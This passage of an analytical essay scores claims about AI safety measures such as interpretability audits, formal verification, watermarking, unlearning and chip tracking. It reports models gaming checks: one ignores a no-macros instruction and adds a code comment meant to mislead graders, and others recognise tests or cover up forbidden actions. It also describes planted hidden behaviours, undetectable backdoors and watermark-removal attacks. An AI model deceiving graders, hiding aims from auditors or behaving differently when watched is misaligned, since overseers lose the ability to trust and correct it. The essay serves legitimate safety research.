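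In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where a simple method worked and ambitious reverse-engineering had not helped. Anthropic also used a similar method for Opus 4.6. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt that described the situation as a test and on a matching prompt that didn't, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations. This made the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test, so they could see whether it still behaved well.

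In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the text tool's descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

These percentages are better for comparing tests than for measuring what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions at 50 random tokens per response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. In a simulated blackmail scenario, this method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

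The audits also helped explain why models misbehaved. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Mythos Preview, after being told not to use macros, used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The tool described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

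The Russian case is the stronger evidence because the researchers found the faulty data. They had no comparable way to confirm the motive in the macro case, although the false statement in the code is suspicious even without the description.

### A test with 56 models

One planted objective is too few to compare auditing methods. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its methods could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, but overt sabotage is an easy case. The next month, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder and broader test. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. There was one model for each combination of a behaviour, one of two ways of teaching it, and one of two ways of training the model not to confess.

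The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
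| A helper model supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and often lowered the success rate when the training against confessing was stronger. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

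The auditing agent was part of the problem, because some tools produced good clues that it didn't use, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so the results don't establish an upper limit on what interpretability could contribute.

An audit can provide useful evidence even when it is far from reliable enough to provide a guarantee. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model has a hidden aim at 10%, and its audits never raise false alarms. If the audit finds 58% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 15%, a clean result lowers the chance to 8.6%. The audit would have to find about 99% of hidden aims for a clean result to lower the chance to 0.1%.

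Assuming no false alarms is optimistic. Each model had only one planted behaviour, so most of the agent's ten guesses were wrong even when it succeeded. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the test also doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop the idea of superposition, unexpectedly supported the case for full understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the early evidence and could study neurons directly. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

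In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job when he counted positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new essay attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models. It also explains how a neuron can seem to have unrelated jobs when it has extended an old one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy".

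Anthropic reached a compatible result the next month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested whether neurons were useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the unlearning methods in the study hid hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

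Even if an auditor can understand each neuron, a large model may use too many at once for the auditor to follow what they do together, unless AI tools can do much of the work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, presents neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In one model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer increased prediction error by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

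Anthropic has meanwhile put less weight on fully understanding models. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6–18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Practical tools had also become more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and several models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

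Translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on models in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### How the claims scored

| Aim | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025: explaining models from their smallest parts is a misguided quest | Undecided |
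| Full understanding | Cammarata, October 2026: most neurons in modern language models have one main job | Undecided |
| Useful evidence | Smith and colleagues, March 2025: sparse autoencoders are not useful enough in practice to be a priority | Borne out |
| Useful evidence | Amodei, April 2025: interpretability will probably be a key part of testing the most capable models | Borne out in a weaker form |
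| Reliable guarantee | Amodei, April 2025: interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Undecided until 2027 |
| Reliable guarantee | Amodei, April 2025: an "MRI for AI" will exist within 5–10 years | Undecided until 2030–2035 |
| Reliable guarantee | Nanda, May 2025: interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI | Undecided |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to explain models fully, which fits what Hendrycks and Hiscott argued. But a change of priorities doesn't prove that full explanation was impossible, and the neuron results are too recent to show whether it has become easier.

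The verdict on sparse autoencoders applies to their practical value in 2025 and 2026. They did help researchers confirm some findings from the text tool. The verdict on Amodei's forecast about testing is weaker because Anthropic has used interpretability in real pre-release audits, but mainly to suggest explanations that other methods must confirm.

If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left, and Lindsey's assessment suggests that it will miss the goal. The table uses the later deadline, the end of 2027. The goal is also to detect "most" problems, which is less than a guarantee. An audit that found nine in ten hidden aims would meet it, but in the earlier example, a model with a clean result would still have about a 1% chance of having a hidden aim. To test fairly whether the goal has been met, an outside group could give auditors a mixture of altered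 and unaltered models and publish both the problems they found and their false alarms.

Nanda's claim has no deadline. The evidence so far supports it, but a much better tool could still prove it wrong.

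## Proving that software and AI systems are safe

In formal verification, engineers write a specification of what a system must do, describe the system in the same mathematical language, and prove that it meets the specification. A program called a proof checker confirms each step. Unlike an interpretability audit, the proof covers every case, but only for the properties in the specification.

Sceptics have given two reasons to doubt that proofs could make AI safe. The first is that proofs take too much skilled labour. The second is that nobody can write down what "safe" means, or describe the physical world accurately enough to prove anything about it. Since 2025, AI has greatly weakened the first objection but has done much less to weaken the second.

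### What a proof covers

*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) gives the example of a program that takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, it computes x/y, and otherwise it computes y/x. Tests with 4 and 2, and then with 8 and 16, run every line without an error. But the program divides by zero if x is 0 and y is −1, or if x is −1 and y is 0. Proving that this never happens would require showing that y can't be 0 when x is smaller, and that x can't be 0 otherwise. Neither is true, so attempting the proof reveals both bugs.

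The seL4 team proved that the code of their microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, always behaves as its specification describes. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers about 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The team expected that verifying a similar kernel would take only six person-years. Changes to the code also required more proof work, and one that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify again.

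The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions) work correctly. Despite such assumptions, verified software has held up well. seL4's website cites a test of C compilers that found wrongly translated code in every compiler tried except CompCert, a verified compiler that the testers examined for six years of processor time.

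### Extending proofs to AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They claimed that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems", and that progress in automated theorem proving and interpretability could make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build. Developers wouldn't need to understand the AI, because they could require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe.

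In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) wanted developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems to have to demonstrate that those systems are safe. They argued, more cautiously, that research could "plausibly" make safety guarantees feasible and keep the systems competitive. For an AI system that runs a power grid, a guarantee would require a mathematical model of the grid, a specification such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout, and a proof that the system keeps the probability within that limit.

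In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that even if someone built a safe AI system, it would be impossible to prove that it was safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Dickson (2024) made the most specific objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, a prover would still need accurate data about the initial state of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal involving biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but didn't consider it a substitute for work on AI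 safety.

The objection that verification takes too much labour came from experience with projects such as seL4. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by the seL4 developer microkerneldude, attributed the high cost of verification mainly to human work. It estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary low-assurance software, and its title predicted that this gap would close.

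### AI takes over the proof writing

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of how much of this labour AI can replace. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years. According to SiliconANGLE, several dozen AI agents finished it in 11 days with limited guidance, writing six billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $150,000. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which.

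On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The released version was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) ran six checkers on this version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all six accepted it.

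AI has also begun to verify ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the method. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

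These proofs total about 180 million lines, which would have taken 18,000 person-years to write by hand at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. But this overstates the work saved, because AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. The Riemann proof shrank to less than 1/220 of its original length, and if the library proofs could shrink as much, they would have taken about 80 person-years at the same rate. Most of the library proofs also establish much less than seL4's proof did, because they show only that a program won't crash, and it could still give wrong answers.

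These proofs establish more in that they don't depend on the compiler, because Claude worked on the compiled machine instructions. However, the instructions were for RISC-V processors, and most servers use x86 chips. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. AI models guided by human experts helped produce the proof.

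Smaller projects don't always succeed. The blog Fiducia describes a four-day attempt at a proof with Claude that cost about $3,000. Claude tried more than 3,000 times to get the code to compile and still left five steps unproved. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the security firm Galois, describes an engineer's better experience, though the engineer still had to act as Claude's project manager.

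### Proving the right thing

A proof checker can't verify that a specification expresses what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The theorem is false if stated for all of Lean's natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

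That mistake would soon be noticed because it makes a proof impossible. A mistake that makes the proof too easy is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45 (9 × 5). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from a condition that can never be met, so the false step became provable.

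Errors also get past human reviewers. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters audited a benchmark for AI-written verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing software systems that scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but the figures come from other researchers.

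AI's biggest successes avoided this problem because a trusted specification already existed. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. "The program doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. When Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib correct, it could use a published standard as the specification. No such standard exists for a chatbot that must never help anyone make a weapon, partly because an otherwise harmless answer can supply the one step a malicious user was missing.

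### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes the original aim as developing a way to build AI that manages physical or computer systems with "quantitative guarantees". A single grant of £18 million would have paid for the machine learning.

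ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, just before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so he expected ordinary models to soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. The programme would concentrate on tools for writing and checking proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems.

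Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gave a further reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann wrote that a timely international consensus on this had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the proof tools.

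Neither reason was that modelling the physical world had proved too hard. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple expected quicker feedback and where engineers have much better models, but it still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

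### Neural networks and the physical world

Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, from the anonymous, undated Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit for such proofs at about a million neurons in specialised cases. Even a proof of local robustness for a much larger model wouldn't show that its answers were safe.

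Another approach is to prove something about the system a network controls. Suppose a network keeps a drone at a set height, and in the engineers' model each correction halves the drone's distance from that height. The square of the distance then falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, which proves that the drone settles at the set height. A quantity that must keep falling in this way is called a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to find one. Ammann considers this promising because checking such a function takes much less work than finding it.

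But the proof covers only the engineers' model of the drone. Suppose a wind that they left out pushes the drone down 2 metres after each correction. A drone that should hover 3 metres above the ground is 2 metres too low after one step and 3 metres too low after two, so it crashes. The engineers can add wind to the model, but then they have to assume a maximum strength for it, which they can base on weather records and test flights. For an AI system that advises a government or designs proteins, nobody knows how to list the relevant factors, let alone set limits on them.

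Proofs can still improve safety by protecting the software around an AI system. In tests run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Similar software could make it harder for an AI agent to break out of the computer it runs on, but couldn't stop the agent from giving harmful advice through a permitted channel.

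### How the claims scored

| Obstacle | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Common objection before 2025: proofs take too much expert work for most software | Overturned for proofs that small libraries don't crash, otherwise undecided |
| Labour | microkerneldude, 2016: verified software will be cheaper than buggy software | Undecided |
| Labour | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023: AI can make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build | Borne out in a weaker form |
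| Specification and modelling | Yampolskiy, 2020: proving an AI system safe is impossible | Undecided |
| Specification and modelling | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023: physical and social systems can be modelled precisely | Undecided |
| Specification and modelling | Dickson, 2024: provers lack the rules and data for strong guarantees about AI in the physical world | Borne out |

The labour objection was fair when people made it, and it may still hold for full proofs of correctness in large programs that change every week. Judging the 2016 forecast would require comparing the whole cost of a verified product, including its specification and later changes, with that of an ordinary one. Tegmark and Omohundro were right about theorem proving, but AI has helped to verify libraries and other ordinary programs, not AGI.

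Dickson's claim was accurate for 2024 to 2026. Faster theorem proving doesn't answer it, because it concerns what goes into the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim could still come true, since they gave no date for it and AI might eventually help scientists build better models of biology or the economy. The table omits the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues because the word "plausibly" makes it impossible to refute.

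## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the seven measures, people were mostly right when they said a measure could be built and when they said a determined opponent could get around it. The wrong claims were either that a measure would withstand attack or that nobody could make it work at all.

Of the 57 verdicts in these cases, 28 are settled and 29 are undecided. A speaker counts once for each claim. Aaronson made one claim for text watermarks and one against in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, so he counts once on each side. "Cannot be done" also includes weaker doubts, such as the word "untested" in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026).

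The table lists the settled verdicts.

| Side | Claim | Speaker and date | Sense | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | A few hundred tokens are enough to detect a text watermark | Aaronson, 2022 | Technical | Borne out |
| Can | Marks can make most AI content identifiable | Brookings, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
| Can | Software can check where a chip is | IAPS, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
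| Can | The technology to locate chips already exists | Foster and Moolenaar, 2025 | Technical | Borne out |
| Can | Training compute works as a first filter | Heim and Koessler, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
| Can | Compute is easy to measure, report and verify | Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Technical | Weaker form |
| Can | Fine-tuning can make a model approximately forget Harry Potter | Eldan and Russinovich, 2023 | Technical | Weaker form |
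| Can | Unlearning lowers hazardous scores at little cost | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
| Can | Even a jailbroken model lacks the unlearned knowledge | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Robustness | Overturned |
| Can | Safeguards in open-weight models can resist tampering | Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024 | Robustness | Overturned |
| Can | ASL-3 security will be in place before models need it | Anthropic, 2023 | Adoption | Weaker form |
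| Can | Interpretability will be a key part of testing top models | Amodei, 2025 | Adoption | Weaker form |
| Can | AI can make provably safe systems routine to build | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Technical | Weaker form |
| Cannot | An AI paraphrase defeats a text watermark | Aaronson, 2022 | Robustness | Borne out |
| Cannot | AI text cannot be reliably detected | Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023 | Technical | Overturned |
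| Cannot | Watermarks don't survive paraphrasing | Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023 | Robustness | Borne out |
| Cannot | No strong watermark is possible | *Watermarks in the Sand*, 2023 | Robustness | Borne out |
| Cannot | Marks are of limited use when stakes are high | Brookings, 2024 | Robustness | Borne out |
| Cannot | Bad actors can trivially defeat the unreleased watermark | OpenAI, 2024 | Robustness | Borne out |
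| Cannot | Nvidia can't track chips after selling them | Nvidia, by May 2025 | Technical | Overturned |
| Cannot | Chip-tracking mandates are untested | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026 | Robustness | Weaker form |
| Cannot | Fixed compute thresholds won't keep up | Hooker, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
| Cannot | Unlearning is unlikely to improve significantly soon | Bogen and colleagues, 2024 | Robustness | Weaker form |
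| Cannot | Filtering training data and retraining is impractical | Deeb and Roger, 2024 | Technical | Overturned |
| Cannot | The highest level of weight security is not currently possible | RAND, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |
| Cannot | Sparse autoencoders are not useful enough to be a priority | Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Technical | Borne out |
| Cannot | Proofs take too much expert work for most software | Common before 2025 | Technical | Overturned for crash proofs of small libraries |
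| Cannot | Provers lack the rules and data for strong guarantees in the physical world | Dickson, 2024 | Technical | Borne out |

### Counting the verdicts

| Side | Borne out | Weaker form | Overturned | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be done | 6 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Cannot be done | 9 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Of the 13 settled "can" claims, 2 turned out to be wrong, compared with 4 of the 15 settled "cannot" claims. The "can" claims appear to have held up slightly better, but changing a few debatable verdicts would reverse that.

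Neither side has a clearly better record, because the counts depend on how a few claims are judged. On the more generous readings of what Sadasivan and colleagues, Nvidia, and Deeb and Roger meant, the doubters have one overturned "cannot" claim in 15. If Foster and Moolenaar also meant a system ready to withstand smugglers, their claim becomes undecided, and if a withdrawn promise counts as a failed one, Anthropic's commitment to SL4 security becomes overturned. The believers then have three overturned claims in 13. If the doubters are instead judged harshly, so that the SIA's description "untested" and Bogen and colleagues' forecast about unlearning count as overturned, the doubters have six in 15.

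Splitting the claims by sense of feasibility makes a bigger difference. None of the nine settled claims that a measure was technically feasible was overturned, but four of the eight doubts about technical feasibility were. Both settled claims that a measure would resist attack were overturned, while none of the seven settled doubts about robustness was. The harsh reading of the doubters would weaken this pattern slightly, because both verdicts it changes concern robustness.

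### Misheard claims and missing assumptions

Some apparent disagreements arise only because the two sides use "feasible" in different senses. Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes encryption backdoors, called location verification unreliable and warned that some methods are easy to spoof. Both could be right, because engineers can build a check that smugglers later learn to fool. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes a similar point about watermarks, arguing that the feasibility clause in the EU's law keeps the law from conflicting with the impossibility results.

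This kind of confusion may explain two of the six overturned claims, Nvidia's and the one by Sadasivan and colleagues, since each was defensible as a description of the situation at the time. It can't explain the claims by Li and colleagues and by Tamirisa and colleagues. Both groups said their safeguards were robust, and the safeguards failed when other researchers tested their robustness.

People also repeat impossibility results without their assumptions. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that robust watermarking "cannot be sustained indefinitely". A legislator, unlike a specialist, probably reads that line without the conditions in mind. Here the omission would do little harm, because *Watermarks in the Sand* also demonstrates its attack in practice. The attack removed three published watermarks from the output of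 a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For one watermark, the detector's average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above that of unmarked text, just under the cutoff for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones.

The result described in Aaronson's lecture is easier to overstate, and some people took it as bad news for interpretability. Cryptographers had shown how to plant a backdoor in a neural network that nobody could find, even with access to every parameter. The proof covered only shallow networks and relied on cryptographic assumptions. It also concerned a flaw planted on purpose, so it doesn't rule out finding an aim that a model picked up in ordinary training.

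Only one of the overturned claims rested on a theorem, the one about detecting AI text, and there the forecast failed, not the theorem.

### Laboratory results

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, one of the early watermarking papers, gives an example that looks conclusive. A short passage contains 28 tokens from a favoured list, where a human writer would be expected to use nine, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion. The scheme's score later fell from 6.2 to 1.6 under attack. The United Nations University also describes work from ETH Zurich on watermarking schemes previously considered secure. Researchers spent under $50 on queries to a watermarked model and learned enough to remove the mark, or to forge it on human writing, more than 80% of the time.

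The overturned claims about unlearning and tamper resistance fit this explanation well, because in both cases the inventors tried a limited set of attacks and other people found more. But laboratory success doesn't have to mislead anyone. Aaronson had a working prototype when he told his audience that it could "all be defeated with enough effort".

The doubters behind all four overturned "cannot" claims made the opposite mistake, assuming that something was impossible because nobody had done it. When Deeb and Roger called filtering a large training set for hazardous biology impractical, nobody had published what resources it required, and it turned out to require few. I would trust a doubter more if they had worked out the resources needed or could name the step that fails. Dickson named such a step, and faster theorem proving has not resolved the objection.

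### What adoption waited for

The delay between building a measure and using it often depends on law or customers. Aaronson hoped in 2022 that future GPT models would include a watermark. By August 2024, OpenAI had had one ready for about a year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. OpenAI announced the watermark's EU rollout in October 2026.

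Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) called the companies' move to marking a "regulatory-driven turn". Uuk mentions evidence that people engage much less with media they know AI made, which gives providers another reason to wait for a law that also binds their rivals.

A law can have this effect before it passes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Nvidia's location tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips when the company made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang faced questions from Congress, which had not yet passed the Chip Security Act.

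Google is a counterexample, since it marked Gemini's text before the EU required it. The highest level of weight security is another, because it still lacks suitable hardware, so no law could bring it into use next month. Adoption explains when companies used a measure, but it doesn't explain any of the overturned verdicts, because none of them concerned adoption.

### Whether interests predicted the errors

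Three of the six overturned claims favoured whoever made them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say that it couldn't track chips, and the inventors of two safeguards were describing their own work. But Foster was promoting his own bill and OpenAI was defending its decision not to release a product, and both were right. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind were right to play down a tool that their own team had been researching.

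Both sides of a dispute can also have money at stake. NBC News reported that six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology had written to congressional leaders supporting the Chip Security Act. Knowing that both sides have an interest doesn't help decide which is right.

Interests may do more to make claims vague than to make them false. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed lawmakers' claim that the technology existed, although Foster said its staff were much more definite in private. A record of only definite public statements will miss this kind of evasion.

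### AI progress as help and hindrance

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, and it now runs many of the conversations in an interpretability audit. But advances in AI have also weakened some safety measures. More efficient training has made fixed compute thresholds less effective, and audits are less reliable because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

*Watermarks in the Sand* predicted in 2023 that progress would favour the attacker, and illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a user asks for a good essay that also passes an arbitrary numerical test. The test is chosen so that only about one of the possible good essays passes. A model able to meet the request would have no freedom in its choice of words, so the essay couldn't carry a watermark. The models of the time couldn't do the necessary arithmetic.

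Sadasivan and colleagues also expected AI progress to defeat detection, but so far it has not. The forecast that held up was made in the same year and about the same trend, but it specified which task would get easier for the attacker. AI progress has little effect on chip location checks, which depend on the speed of light and on keeping a key secret.

### Opponents and hidden failures

A verified compression library cannot crash in the ways its proof rules out if the proof's assumptions hold, so nobody is trying to make it do so. Watermarks, unlearning, location checks and weight security all face people who can change their methods after seeing the defence. How much these people must spend or risk on each attempt matters a great deal. Attackers can query a watermarked model for $50, or fine-tune an open-weight model on two chips in less than a day, and then try again. A smuggler who tests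 a way around a location check risks a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars and possibly a prison sentence. Location checks may therefore hold up better than unlearning did, although smugglers have not yet tested this.

Compute thresholds and interpretability fit this division less well. A developer can legally avoid a threshold by training a smaller model. In an interpretability audit, the opponent may be the model itself, if training has led it to hide something.

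Claims are settled more often when people can see failures. Researchers with a detector or a copy of the weights can show that a watermark or an unlearning method has failed, and 14 of the 20 verdicts on these two measures are settled. For weight security and interpretability, where a theft or a hidden aim may never be discovered, only 4 of 15 are settled. None of the 15 is overturned, but this is weak evidence that the claims were sound. Part of the difference in how many are settled is due to deadlines, since several interpretability forecasts run to 2027 or later.

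A failure can also be visible to researchers but hidden from everyone else. When a teacher checks an essay, a missing watermark "rules almost nothing out", as the United Nations University puts it. A forged watermark would be worse, because it looks like a real one and points to an innocent person.

### Limits of the record

There are only seven cases, and they were included partly because people argued about them in public. Adding measures that companies adopted without dispute would probably raise the score of people who said safety measures were feasible, while adding proposals that were dropped before anyone wrote about them would lower it. Only definite claims could be scored, which leaves out many careful experts.

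Counting each verdict separately also overstates how independent they are. Five of the seven settled doubts about robustness concern text watermarks, and all five depend largely on the fact that rewording removes the mark. If those five were counted as one claim, 4 of the doubters' 11 settled claims would have been overturned, instead of 4 of 15.

A more serious problem is that each claim's sense and verdict were decided together, with the outcome already known. Foster and Moolenaar's claim, for example, can be read as a technical claim that was borne out or as a claim about robustness that is undecided. Choices like this may explain some of the neat pattern by sense. Readers who don't know what happened could check this by judging from the original statements which sense each speaker meant.

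Twenty-nine verdicts are still undecided. Depending on how they turn out, events could overturn between 2 and 20 of the 31 "can" claims and between 4 and 15 of the 26 "cannot" claims. Those ranges are too wide to serve as a base rate, which would have to come from fields with a longer history, such as pollution control or arms control.

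## How such claims fared in pollution control and arms control

Pollution control has a longer record than AI safety. Since 1981, US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, and economists have later checked some of the estimates. An industry that calls a rule impossible often means that complying would be ruinously expensive, so a cost estimate is similar to a feasibility claim, though not quite the same.

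### Forecast and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared cost forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. They used the agencies' own forecasts, not industry's, and allowed a margin of 25% either way. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The other 11 forecasts weren't necessarily accurate. In a 1999 draft covering 25 rules, they judged five forecasts accurate and six impossible to assess.

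The pattern disappears for the cost of removing each unit of pollution, which EPA and OSHA overestimated about as often as they underestimated. Total costs often came in low because the rules achieved less than planned. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." If an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each but only 60 do, the total is $12 million instead of $20 million, and the forecast counts as too high even though the agency had the cost per plant right. Industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply.

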